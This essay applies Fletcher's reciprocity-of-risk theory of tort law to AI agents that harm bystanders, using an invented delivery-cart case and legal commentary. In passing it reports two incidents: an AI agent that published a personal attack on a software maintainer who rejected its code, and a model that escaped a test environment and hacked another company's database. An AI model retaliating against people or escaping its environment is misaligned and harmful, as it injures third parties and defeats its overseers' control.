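# Reciprocity of risk as a test for AI agents that endanger bystanders

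## Bystanders, AI agents and two ways to judge a risk

Reciprocity of risk is an idea from the theory of accident law. Under this idea, people must accept the dangers that everyone creates for everyone else, such as the ordinary dangers of traffic, but anyone injured by a one-sided danger has a right to compensation, however useful the activity that caused it. On the main rival view, a risk is acceptable if no other available course would have brought a lower sum of expected harm and precaution costs, regardless of who gets hurt. Both ideas are now relevant to deployed AI agents, which are AI systems that people have put to use in the world and that act on their own, for example by driving, sending messages or changing files.

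Both ideas can be applied to an invented case. A grocer uses an AI agent to drive a fleet of wheeled carts that carry orders along the pavement. The agent takes a corner slightly too fast for the wet paving, and a heavily loaded cart slides through the open front of a pottery and breaks $6,000 worth of finished work. The grocer had taken reasonable care. It had tested the agent for months, capped the carts' speed at a brisk walk and kept staff watching the fleet from a control room. The only other available precaution, having an employee walk beside every cart, would have cost many times the damage it prevented. The potter uses no AI agent and has never bought anything from the grocer. It is not obvious who should bear the $6,000 loss.

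### The legal terms and the parties

Disputes like this one belong to tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, defines a tort as an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to persons or property. Unlike contractual duties, which people choose to take on, tort duties apply without anyone's agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that everyone has the matching rights against everyone else without first having done anything to acquire them. The injured person brings the claim herself and must show that the defendant more probably than not committed the wrong. If she succeeds, she normally receives damages, a sum of money for the loss. In a limited range of cases, the court instead issues an injunction, which orders the defendant to stop.

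Without a rule of liability, the potter gets nothing. Losses remain where they fall by default, which Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes as the most basic rule and one that people often overlook. The potter needs a legal ground to move the $6,000 loss to anyone else, and there are two main kinds.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that a company owes this care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The potter can therefore sue a grocer she has never dealt with. Good intentions are no defence. In the leading case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a farmer was warned that his hayrick might catch fire. He tried to reduce the danger but increased it, and the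 fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable anyway, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have done.

The grocer, however, meets that standard. One test of reasonable care is the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Herbosch's *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) explains that under this formula, liability arises only when preventing the harm would have cost less than the harm expected without prevention. Putting an employee beside every cart would have cost far more than the expected harm, so the potter's negligence claim would probably fail.

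Under strict liability, she would not need to prove that the grocer was at fault, because people under that rule must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson, 2026) gives dynamite users and lion tamers as familiar examples. American courts apply the rule to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone injured by a defective product can also recover without proving that the seller was negligent, though she still has to prove the defect.

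How far any of this applies to AI is unsettled. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, and that no state court has clearly decided whether software counts as a product. He also points to a gap in negligence law. The duty of care covers bodily injury and damage to property, such as broken pots, but it covers purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. Someone defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent may therefore have no claim against anyone.

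The developer builds the model. In this case, it is the AI company that trained the cart's driving system. The deployer, here the grocer, puts the agent to work. The user, here the customer whose order sends the cart out, gives the agent tasks. One party may fill all three roles, as when a company builds an agent and runs it in its own business. Ramakrishnan mentions an incident in July 2026 in which a model escaped from an OpenAI test environment and hacked another company's database. In that incident, the developer also ran the system.

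The potter is a bystander, someone exposed to an agent's risks who neither uses the agent nor has a contract with those who run it. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* states that liability falls on people and institutions, never on machines, so the agent itself owes her nothing. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that a California statute, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a standalone defence. A court that judges an agent is therefore judging the conduct or obligations of those who built it, ran it or gave it instructions.

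### The two tests

The reciprocity test comes from Fletcher (1972), *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*. A court applying it compares the risk that injured the victim with the risks the victim imposed in return. If the first was "greater in degree and different in order," it was nonreciprocal, or one-sided, and the victim has a right to compensation. If the two parties exposed each other to roughly the same danger, the victim bears the loss. In the cart example, the court would compare the danger the grocer's fleet poses to the potter with the danger she poses to the grocer, without considering the convenience of cheap deliveries. Her kiln and clay pose no comparable danger to a company across town, so the risk appears at first to be one-sided.

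The expected-harm test compares the available courses of action. For the carts, these might be running them as the grocer did, running them at half that speed, sending an employee with each one, or delivering by van. For each course, the test multiplies the size of every possible harm by its probability, adds up the results, and then adds the cost of the precautions. A one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking $6,000 worth of pots, for example, counts as $6. The right course is the one with the lowest total, regardless of whether the remaining harm falls on the potter, a customer or the grocer.

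The two tests reflect different ideas of what tort law is for. *What Is a Tort?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) sets out one leading account, in which liability rules exist to promote the welfare of society by discouraging wasteful behaviour and placing the costs of accidents on those best able to bear them. That view is strong among American lawyers, while judges and scholars in other common law countries more often tie torts to what people morally owe one another. The expected-harm test will seem natural to someone who starts from social welfare, but anyone who starts from what people owe one another will at least want to know why the potter should pay for other people's groceries.

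### What it can mean to judge an agent

So far the dispute has been about money after an accident. But a judge, a regulator and an engineer at the AI company may each have reason to evaluate the agent that drives the carts, and each would be deciding something different.

A judge decides who pays after the damage is done. A regulator decides whether the agent may run at all, or on what conditions, usually before anything has gone wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe one form this could take for the most capable AI systems, a licensing regime under which companies must seek permission before they develop or deploy them. A court considering an injunction also decides whether to allow the agent to run. An engineer has to decide what rule the agent should follow when it chooses among actions, including when every available action endangers somebody.

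Fletcher argues that a victim of one-sided risk should be compensated for losing some of the security that everybody else enjoys. That loss does not by itself entitle her to have the activity stopped, because the interests of society may often require some people to bear more risk than others. By that reasoning, the grocer could owe the potter for every broken bowl and still be free to send out the carts.

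His cases do not raise the question of what rule the agent itself should follow. A reservoir does not choose where to burst, and a human pilot or driver chooses for himself, but a developer can shape an AI agent's choice in advance. Suppose a child steps in front of the cart, which cannot brake in time and can avoid the child only by steering into the pottery. Nearly everyone would want the cart to hit the pots. The expected-harm test readily gives that answer, since a serious injury to a child far outweighs the loss of a few thousand dollars of stoneware. The reciprocity test helps much less. Neither the child nor the potter endangers the grocer in any comparable way, so both face a one-sided risk. Each would have a right to compensation, but that does not tell the agent which way to steer.

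The swerve was right, but it leaves the potter $6,000 short, and the calculation that justified it does not by itself settle whether she should bear that loss. She has in effect paid for a rescue that she had no part in and that was necessary only because of the grocer's business. A defender of the expected-harm test can also address her claim, but only with a further argument about how the prospect of paying would change the way grocers and potters behave in future.

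A test may therefore work for one of these decisions and fail for another. An objection to reciprocity as a rule for steering carts does not necessarily apply to it as a rule for paying potters. Likewise, a developer who shows that its agent always picks the least harmful action has so far answered only the engineer's question.

### Why bystanders are the hard case

The grocer's customer is in a much easier position than the potter. She accepted terms of service when she signed up, and those terms may specify who pays if a cart damages her gate. She can refuse the product and carry her own shopping. If she does order, she shares in the time or money the carts save. Each of these facts is a reason to leave at least some of the risk with her. Herbosch similarly argues that it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable when, for example, a doctor relies on an AI tool while fully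 aware of its error rate, and that liability rules can push people who know of a danger to behave sensibly around it.

None of this applies to the potter. She has seen no terms, she could refuse the carts only by moving her shop, and the savings went to other people. Contracts between the AI company, the grocer and the customers may divide the risk among them without covering her. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI, concludes that where no contract deals with harm to outsiders, a stranger has only the remedy the common law gives her, if any. The choice of test therefore matters most for bystanders, because no agreement has settled the question in advance.

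In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch uses incentives to argue for protecting the same group. He contrasts people who choose to rely on an agent with people who never had the choice, such as a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, or a patient whose doctor runs a scan through an AI system without telling them. (The patient normally has a contract with the doctor or the hospital, so only the cyclist is a bystander in the sense used here.) One reason for leaving a loss with the victim is that it encourages people to avoid danger, but it cannot have that effect on someone who does not know the system is there. He concludes that involuntary victims should have a claim against both developer and deployer. The developer would be strictly liable, and the deployer would owe a duty of care that rises with what it knows about the agent. His reasoning does not depend on whether the risk was one-sided,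 so agreement that bystanders deserve protection does not by itself favour either test.

The difference between users and bystanders is still one of degree. Once carts become a familiar sight, the potter could move her best work away from the door, and a rule that always compensated her in full would give her less reason to do so. Bystanders also receive benefits they never asked for. Herbosch gives the example of self-driving cars that lower the accident rate for everyone on the road, including people who would never buy one. He sees such benefits as a reason for society to bear part of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies. If the grocer's carts replace vans, the potter's street may be safer than it was. One difference between the two tests is whether they count such a benefit against her claim.

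Most of the theory is older than the technology. Fletcher wrote about a reservoir that flooded a mine, a ship that battered a dock in a storm, falling aircraft, blasting and cars. Ramakrishnan observes that even the scholarship on AI liability has mostly concerned systems built for a single job, such as driving or medical diagnosis, and that much of it predates general-purpose models that can act as agents in almost any line of work. The risks also vary from one agent to another. Henderson, who opposes strict liability for AI harms as a class, notes that an AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot. Similarly, a verdict on the grocer's carts would not settle the case of an agent that sends email. When a claim below about AI agents comes from a particular author, that author is named. The other claims about AI agents, including everything about the potter,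 are extensions of the older theory that Fletcher did not make.

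## How Fletcher's reciprocity test works

After an accident, a court that follows Fletcher has two separate questions to answer. It has to decide whether the victim has a right to compensation, which depends only on the risks that the victim and the defendant created for each other. It then has to decide whether it is fair to make this particular defendant pay. The usefulness of the defendant's activity has no bearing on either question, and nor does the effect of the judgment on how other people will behave. Fletcher developed the theory by arguing through old cases and did not write it out as a checklist, but it comes down to five steps:

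1. Identify what each party was doing when the harm occurred, and what danger each activity created for the other party.
2. Fix the community of risk, meaning the group (all motorists, say, or all the residents of a district) whose ordinary dangers serve as the baseline.
3. Compare the two risks in degree and in order, to decide whether the defendant's was one-sided.
4. Ask whether the defendant has an excuse, such as having had no way to know of the danger.
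5. Order the defendant to pay if there is no excuse.

### The comparison in four kinds of accident

*Rylands v. Fletcher* is an English case from the 1860s. The plaintiff, a mine operator, happened to share the theorist's surname. The defendant built a reservoir on his own land, and the water broke through into an abandoned mine shaft underneath and flooded the plaintiff's coal mine. Building the reservoir was legal. The engineers and contractors had been careless, but the defendant was not liable for their carelessness because they were independent contractors. The plaintiff still won, in the Exchequer Chamber and then in the House of Lords.

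Fletcher was not satisfied with the judges' reasons. Justice Blackburn relied on the fact that a body of water will "naturally do mischief" if it escapes. But the same is true of water in a pipe or fire in a fireplace, and Blackburn would hardly have wanted strict liability for those. Lord Cairns called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land, which Fletcher thinks is closer to the right reason. The reservoir was out of place in a mining district. It exposed the miners to a danger that was not part of their way of life, and they did not expose the reservoir's owner to any comparable danger.

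Fletcher then moves the reservoir to textile country, among numerous mills, dams and other reservoirs. There each owner threatens the others with flooding, and the victim of a burst has no claim. Strict liability would only replace the risk of suffering a flood with the risk of having to pay for one. The reservoir and the care that went into it are the same in both versions, and only the neighbours differ. So nobody can classify an AI agent as a one-sided risk by inspecting the agent alone. The grocer's carts might be one-sided on a street of small workshops and reciprocal in a warehouse district where every firm runs a fleet.

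The other leading case is *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1910. The steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth one November night, but the wind was by then too strong for it to leave. It stayed tied up through a two-day storm that battered it against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court accepted that the captain had acted reasonably, since putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. It still made the shipping company pay, because the captain had in effect used someone else's property to save the ship.

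Fletcher argues that the two cases are alike because each defendant created a risk of a different order from any that the plaintiff created in return. They otherwise seem to have little in common, since building a reservoir does not use a neighbour's property and mooring a ship is a normal use of a dock. If two sailors had tied their ships to a single buoy in rough weather, each ship might have scraped the other and neither owner could have complained. Fletcher admits that *Vincent* is an imperfect example, because the dock owners and the shipping company were doing business and could have agreed in advance who would pay for storm damage. He therefore treats the shipowner as someone who never had to bargain with dock owners. The potter has the same kind of relationship to the grocer.

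The test treats plane crashes differently depending on what the plane hits. Houses pose no danger to the planes that fly over them, so when a falling plane destroys a roof, the homeowner has a claim even if the pilot and the airline took every care. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other, so after a mid-air collision, a plane's owner has to prove that the other side flew or maintained its aircraft negligently.

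Similarly, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the owner of an ordinary pet is not. Fletcher argues that most households have pets, children or friends who create some risk for the neighbours, and that these risks offset one another. Someone who brings an unruly horse into the city exceeds this shared level of risk. The risks evidently do not have to be identical, since one family's dog can offset another family's children. Fletcher acknowledges the difficulty of deciding how different two risks can be and still offset each other.

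### Negligence and deliberate harm

Fletcher applies one test to both negligence and strict liability, which lawyers usually treat as opposites, by changing the baseline against which the defendant's risk is compared. In strict liability cases, such as those involving a reservoir or a leopard, the baseline is the innocuous risks of everyday life in the community at large. In negligence cases, such as those involving driving or skiing, it is the ordinary risks of that activity. Motorists endanger one another all the time, sometimes gravely, so a driver who is hurt in ordinary traffic bears her own loss. But a driver who runs a red light creates a danger that the others are not creating for him, so he has to pay for the harm that results.

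Running a red light arguably creates the same kind of danger as ordinary driving, but more of it. So when the parties share an activity, a large enough difference in the degree of risk seems to be enough, even though Fletcher's formula also requires a difference in order.

A community of risk can contain smaller ones. Keeping a pet is a reciprocal risk across a whole town, driving is reciprocal among people who drive normally, and Fletcher suggests that negligent driving might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. He uses this to explain the traditional rule that denied compensation to careless victims. A victim who had also put the defendant at excessive risk had made the risks between them reciprocal. But he notes that many careless victims endanger only themselves, like a rider who does not look where he is going, and that any reason for denying them compensation must come from outside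 the reciprocity test. If the potter stacks her best bowls beside the open door, she endangers her own stock and not the grocer's carts, so her claim under the test is as strong as before.

Deliberate harm fits Fletcher's test least naturally. He takes a Missouri case in which a landlord lunged at a woman and her husband with a pair of pliers. He describes an assault as "a rapid acceleration of risk, directed at a specific victim," which sets it apart from any danger the couple might have been creating in return. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, marvels at the "apparent straight face" with which Fletcher wrote this. The description is odd because most people would say that hitting someone is wrong for more reasons than the high probability of hurting them. But it helps explain why courts eventually stopped requiring proof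 of malice, since the victim loses the same security whatever the attacker felt about her.

That feature would be convenient in cases about AI agents. Suppose an agent wipes a stranger's files because they are in the way of its task. People may disagree for years about whether the agent intended to harm anyone, but a court that applied the reciprocity test could compare the risks without settling that question.

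### Equal security and waiver

Fletcher bases the comparison of risks on a principle modelled on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued in 1958 that everyone involved in or affected by a practice should be equally free, and as free as they can be together. Fletcher substitutes security for liberty, so that everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Nobody can demand complete safety, because then nobody could drive or keep a dog. But a person harmed by a risk above the shared level had less security than other people, and compensation substitutes for the security she lacked.

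This explains why some victims can recover, and Fletcher uses the idea of waiver to explain why others cannot. A motorist has given up some of her own security in exchange for doing something that endangers others to the same extent. She has not consented in any ordinary sense and may never have thought about it, but she makes the waiver by driving. The potter, who runs no carts or agents, has made no such waiver.

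*Losee v. Buchanan* (1873) shows why actual conduct matters. A steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbour's property. The neighbour argued that those responsible for it were liable without proof of negligence, but a New York court disagreed, rejecting *Rylands* as contrary to American law. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," the judge wrote. He reasoned that the neighbour is compensated by the general good, in which he shares, and by his right to put the same things on his own land.

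The appeal to the general good resembles the expected-harm test. The appeal to equal rights sounds more like reciprocity, but it requires much less than Fletcher's test does. The neighbour only had to be free to run a boiler, whether or not he had one. By that reasoning, the potter has no claim against the grocer, because she is free to buy a fleet of carts herself. Fletcher counts only the risks that people actually impose on each other, so the potter keeps her full claim if she could endanger the grocer but does not.

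Fletcher is less definite about when the victim must have imposed these risks. He mentions Charles Fried's *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), which describes a "risk pool" in which risks that people create at different times can offset one another. Suppose a driver runs down a pedestrian walking to her own parked car. She endangers nobody at that moment, but she would have been driving a few minutes later. Fletcher leaves the case open. Under Fried's approach, the potter's claim might be weaker if she ran a delivery cart last year, or even if she has one on order.

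### The paradigm of reasonableness

Fletcher calls the rival approach the "paradigm of reasonableness." It is essentially the expected-harm test used as a rule of liability. The court decides whether the risk was unreasonable by weighing its expected harm against its benefits. If the risk was worth taking, the victim recovers nothing. The approach therefore treats the victim's right to compensation and the defendant's duty to pay as a single question.

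The two approaches often lead to the same result. When two drivers collide and neither has done anything unusual, neither owes the other anything, either because the risks were mutual or because driving is worth its accidents. The results differ when a useful activity endangers outsiders. Fletcher's examples include a streetcar company that knows its cars occasionally jump the tracks, and a timber business that floats logs downriver knowing that they might cause a flood and ruin a farmer's crops. If better rails would cost the public more than the accidents do, the streetcar company owes its victims nothing under the paradigm of reasonableness. Under the reciprocity test, both businesses have to pay. The grocer is in the same position, since a court would probably find its carts reasonable and the potter is an outsider.

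Fletcher thinks the rival approach gained acceptance partly because lawyers stopped distinguishing justification from excuse. A justified act, such as self-defence, is right or at least permissible, so other people may do the same in similar circumstances. An excused act is still wrong, but the person who did it cannot fairly be made to answer for it, as when a court acquits a killer who was insane. When an act creates a risk, its justification depends on the costs and benefits of the risk, whoever took it. Whether the act is excused depends on the person, and in particular on whether he could have resisted a threat or discovered a danger.

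Fletcher's pivotal case is *Brown v. Kendall*, a Massachusetts decision of 1850. Kendall was beating two fighting dogs with a stick to separate them, and as he raised it he hit Brown in the eye. Under the older law, Brown only had to show that Kendall had struck him, and Kendall then had to prove an excuse. Chief Justice Shaw instead required Brown to prove that Kendall had not taken ordinary care. Later judges came to assess ordinary care by weighing a risk against its benefits, even when people took the risk knowingly. A good justification for taking a risk therefore became a complete defense against a claim by the person it injured.

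Under the reciprocity test, a justification does not release the defendant from liability. The ship's captain in Duluth was right to stay at the dock, but the company still had to pay for the damage. Likewise, the cart's swerve into the pottery to avoid a child was justified, but the potter can still claim her $6,000. An excuse would release the defendant, but the victim would keep her right even though she could not enforce it against him. Fletcher suggests that this right might give her priority in a social insurance scheme.

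Many readers have taken Fletcher's article as a proposal to rebuild tort law around reciprocity, and Hurd understands him to hold that reciprocity should take priority whenever the two approaches conflict. Fletcher's later accounts are more guarded. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he describes the article as above all a contribution to the intellectual history of tort liability. In *Remembering Gary-and Tort Theory* (2002), he says that he "implicitly favored" reciprocity but never believed in a synthesis that could resolve the conflict. The original article is much more partisan, and ends with the question of whether courts should "surrender the individual to the demands of maximizing utility." Still, anyone who adopts reciprocity as the sole standard for judging AI agents claims more for it than Fletcher later did.

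### Compulsion and unavoidable ignorance

Fletcher recognises two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance, and he finds both in an English case of 1616, *Weaver v. Ward*. The judges imagined a man whose hand someone else seizes and uses to strike a third person, which is an example of compulsion. They also imagined a man who fires a musket just as somebody runs in front of it, which is an example of unavoidable ignorance.

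The modern example of compulsion is *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941). A New York cab driver with a gunman on his running board jumped out while the cab was still moving, close to a crowd of pedestrians. Fletcher excuses the driver because nobody can fairly demand that a man stay in a car with a gun pointed at him, but he does not try to justify the jump, which on balance put more lives in danger. Fletcher would extend the same excuse to a pilot who could escape a comparable threat only by taking off and who then crashed, even though strict liability normally covers damage on the ground. People who created the emergency themselves cannot use this excuse.

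Compulsion will rarely excuse a company that runs AI agents. Fletcher says that excuses can express compassion for human failings in times of stress, but people usually decide how a delivery cart should behave in an emergency months beforehand, when they are not under that stress. The excuse would fit better if a hacker took over the carts, like the man who seizes another's hand, provided that the grocer had not left the system open to attack.

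Unavoidable ignorance is the more promising excuse for such a company. In *Smith v. Lampe* (1933), a man heard a tug heading for the shore in dense fog and honked his horn to warn it off. The tug's captain happened to be expecting a signal to guide him into port, so he steered towards the honking and ran aground. Anyone who knew this would have wanted the honking stopped, but the man could not have been expected to find out. In *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.* (1942), a company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. The Utah court rejected the farmer's claim because it did not think the company should have anticipated this reaction. The court treated this as a question of causation, but Fletcher thinks it was in effect applying the excuse of ignorance, and that the excuse therefore applies even to blasting, a standard example of strict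 liability.

Hurd asks why the theory should allow excuses at all. She interprets it as a theory of unjust enrichment, in which people who endanger others one-sidedly benefit at their expense. On that view an excuse should not matter, just as someone who takes your umbrella in the honest belief that it is his still has to give it back. Fletcher has a partial answer, because he bases the claim on the security the victim lost and not on what the defendant gained. He also argues that if the defendant has an excuse, there is no more reason to make him pay than to make an arbitrary third person pay. That argument is persuasive for the man honking in the fog, who had nothing to gain, but less so for a business. The grocer earns money from the carts, which is some reason to make the grocer pay rather than a third person.

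### When ignorance excuses the people behind an AI agent

The novelty of AI agents helps their victims show that the risks are different in order, because a new kind of agent tends to create dangers unlike those its neighbours create. Novelty alone is not enough, since a small pavement robot may be unprecedented and still be no more dangerous than a cat. At the next stage of the test, novelty may defeat the victims, because the newer the danger, the more easily the deployer can say that nobody could have known about it.

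Fletcher's theory would sometimes excuse the harm an AI agent causes. In a case like *Smith v. Lampe*, one of the grocer's carts might beep twice to warn a pedestrian. Around the corner, a crane operator takes the beeps as the agreed signal to lower his load and crushes a parked van. The grocer would have a good excuse, because the agent did what any sensible driver might have done and neither the grocer nor the developer had any way to learn about the signal. But if the same excuse covered everything surprising that an AI agent does, the victim's right would be worth very little.

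One limit depends on what the defendant did not know. According to the account of *Rylands* in *Losee v. Buchanan*, the reservoir's owners did not know about the old mine workings underneath it, and they still had to pay. The blasting company in the mink case did not have to pay. A plausible way to reconcile the two cases is to distinguish the kind of harm from how it happens. Anyone who builds a reservoir knows that it might burst and flood the neighbours, even if he cannot know by what route. The blasting company had no reason to expect that mink would kill their young. If this distinction is sound, the obscurity of a model's inner workings is no defence for its developer. The grocer may never discover why the agent took the corner too fast, but the grocer knew that a heavy cart can slide into things.

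The excuse also expires once the risk is known. Fletcher says he would be surprised if the mink case came out the same way again for a company that knew about the mink. After the first crushed van, the grocer knows about the beeping. If the grocer reports it, so does the developer, which may have supplied the same agent to hundreds of other businesses. The developer could then warn them all or change the signal. A single accident can therefore end the excuse for many defendants at once, which would not have happened with a horn in the fog. Incidents that make the news can have the same effect. Since the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026, developers can hardly claim that they could not have anticipated another one.

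People can lose the excuse of ignorance before anything has gone wrong if they had reason to ask questions and did not. Fletcher (2002), in *The Fault of Not Knowing*, argues that a person is at fault for his ignorance when he had a chance to correct a mistaken belief and did not take it. One of his examples is a doctor named Pierce, whose patient died after he treated her by applying kerosene-soaked rags to her skin. Pierce meant well, but the nature of the treatment gave him reason to suspect it was dangerous, and a little consultation would have confirmed that it was. The farmer with the smouldering hayrick could likewise have listened to his neighbours.

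Fletcher contrasts them with the carriers in the US Supreme Court's *Parrot v. Wells, Fargo & Co* (1873). In San Francisco in 1866, the company's agents received a crate that was leaking an unknown liquid and tried to open it with a hammer and chisel. It contained nitroglycerine, which exploded and damaged several large buildings. The company was not liable, because almost no one in its position would have recognised the danger at the time. Most deployers of AI agents are closer to Pierce. The grocer can run trials, ask the developer what has gone wrong elsewhere and read reports about similar fleets. If any of these would have revealed the danger, the grocer's ignorance was avoidable.

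A harder case is a developer that has asked everyone and still cannot predict what its agent will do in unfamiliar surroundings. Fletcher discusses a relevant example from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. A blind man is not at fault if he falls into a hole he had no reason to expect. But if he tries to drive a car, he cannot plead that he did not see the other vehicle, because he knew he was blind and should have taken that into account. Similarly, a developer that knows it cannot predict its agent's behaviour, and releases the agent where it could seriously hurt people, should not be able to use that inability as an excuse. This argument is strongest when the developer can already name the kind of harm it fears. Everyone who tries something new knows that it might have unexpected consequences, and if that general awareness were enough, the man who honked in the fog would have lost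 too.

This leaves open how much testing and asking is enough. The expected-harm test would return at the fourth step if the grocer had to go on testing until another week of trials would cost more than the accidents it could be expected to prevent. Fletcher concedes that judges can set the level of an excuse with future behaviour in mind, but he prefers to ask what one can fairly demand of a person in the circumstances. The official report of *The Nitroglycerine Case* offers a more concrete standard, the care that a prudent person would take if "the whole risk were his own." A judge could ask whether the grocer would have tested the carts for longer if the pots had belonged to the grocer.

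An excuse is personal, so the developer and the deployer may not both have one. If a developer saw its agent misjudge wet surfaces in testing and said nothing, it has no excuse, but a small shop that asked the right questions could have one. The grocer in the original example has no excuse, because it put loaded carts on a public pavement and didn't need expertise to know that paving gets slippery in the rain. If the risk to the potter was one-sided, the grocer owes her $6,000.

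## Deciding whether an agent's risks are one-sided

The grocer runs a fleet of heavy carts and the potter runs none, but before comparing their risks, a court has to decide whom to attribute the agent's risk to, which other risks can offset it, and whose knowledge determines the probabilities. Each of these choices can reverse the result.

### Whose risk it is

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) says the change responded to a request for a minor performance improvement. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words.

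Shambaugh tells the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator mostly answered its messages in a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but kept the agent running for six days after it appeared.

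The agent itself is the least useful choice for the party that created the risk, because it has no body or property of its own that the victim could endanger in return. Damage to the computer it runs on harms the computer's owner. If the agent were treated as the other party, every risk would be one-sided, and there would be no risk in return to compare.

The operator is a better candidate. Two private individuals can easily endanger each other, and Shambaugh could have harmed the operator's reputation. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them. However, the operator was anonymous and had put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. On this count the risk was clearly one-sided, and these precautions had made it more so by reducing the danger to the operator but not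 to anyone the agent might write about.

The test is harder to apply to the developers. The operator switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A company whose models drive many agents endangers many strangers, while any one stranger poses almost no risk to the company. If we attribute the risk to the developer, it is one-sided in nearly every injury, even when the victim runs an identical agent.

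Fletcher avoids this result for cars. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.*, a California case, the question was whether a bystander injured by a defective car could recover from the manufacturer. Fletcher says the real issue in such cases is whether motorists as a group should pay more for their cars to cover the compensation. He would charge them because motoring as a whole imposes a one-sided risk on pedestrians. He in effect treats the manufacturer as a stand-in for its customers. On the same reasoning, an AI developer would stand in for the people who run its agents, and a court would compare the risks that those people and the victim create for each other. The potter would keep her claim, but another grocer with a similar fleet would have to show that something was wrong with the cart that hit his.

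Yao also discusses the attack on Shambaugh, but to determine who should be liable for it. Yao divides the incident into stages, using the agent's logs where they exist. The operator set a lawful goal, the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack, and the agent then published the attack without human review. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer may bear the main liability if the system could publish damaging claims without any check. This analysis doesn't cover the risks Shambaugh had imposed in return, so a court that uses the reciprocity test needs to compare risks separately for each person he sues.

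In this case, the comparison depends less on missing evidence than Yao's analysis does. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity. He put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Responsibility would be quite different in each version, but in all of them someone endangered Shambaugh's reputation far more than he was endangering theirs.

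### Which risks can offset it

Most bystanders do something that endangers other people. Suppose Ann's agent operates a small robot that clears snow from her street, and the robot gives her neighbour Ben a 4 in a million chance of injury each year. Ben has no agent, but he drives, which gives Ann a 5 in a million chance of an equally serious injury.

If only automated actions count, the comparison is 4 to 0 and Ann's risk is one-sided. If every risk of bodily injury counts, it is 4 to 5, and Ben has no claim when the robot breaks his ankle. If Ann also drives as much as Ben does, the broad count becomes 9 to 5, and the difference is the robot's 4. So on the broad count, Ann can run the robot without owing Ben anything only if she drives much less than he does, or not at all. Some people may find that fair, since it lets everyone impose a similar amount of risk in whatever way they choose,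 but the comparison no longer tests whether snow robots in particular are a one-sided risk.

Fletcher recognized that it can be hard to decide whether two risks offset each other. If one man owns a dog and his neighbour owns a cat, the risks presumably do. He is less sure about a car and a bicycle, or about a man who plays baseball in the street and another who hunts quail in the woods behind his house. One could say that all sports that send objects through the air create the same kind of risk, whether the objects are baseballs, arrows or bullets. He concedes that choosing the level of generality is "patently a matter of judgment" and that it relies on metaphors and images. In a footnote, he suggests that communities of risk are hard to define because modern communities overlap and their members do many different things, and that this difficulty may help explain why the rival approach is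 so attractive today.

Hurd quotes the passage about arrows and bullets, and is puzzled that Fletcher did not abandon his theory after writing it. She gives the example of a man who owns an ocelot, a wildcat that tends to pounce from high places, and a neighbour who hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Both create "risks from above," but so do people who fly planes, keep pigeons or play golf. A judge comparing the danger from two dogs could look at rottweiler bites, dog bites, animal bites, wounds from sharp objects, or physical harm in general. Everything resembles everything else in some respects and differs in others, so Hurd sees no principled way to choose. The judge could use whichever category has good statistics, but then the victim's rights would depend on which data someone happened to record.

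She also objects on administrative grounds. On her reading of Fletcher, exposing someone to a one-sided risk wrongs them even if no injury follows. A consistent system would therefore replace most lawsuits with a fund. Owners of large cars would pay into it for the extra danger to small ones, and so would people with handguns, unlit staircases or dead trees. Even a dispute between two neighbours would be hard to settle. To decide whether a pit bull creates a one-sided risk for a man who keeps only goldfish, someone would have to consider his tractor, his pond, his child's boomerang and his store of poison.

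Hurd gives this objection less weight than the conceptual one, and part of it depends on her reading of Fletcher. Fletcher asks courts to act only after an injury, when they have to compare just the two people in front of them. Courts then don't need the fund, but they still need the inventory if every risk between those two people is relevant.

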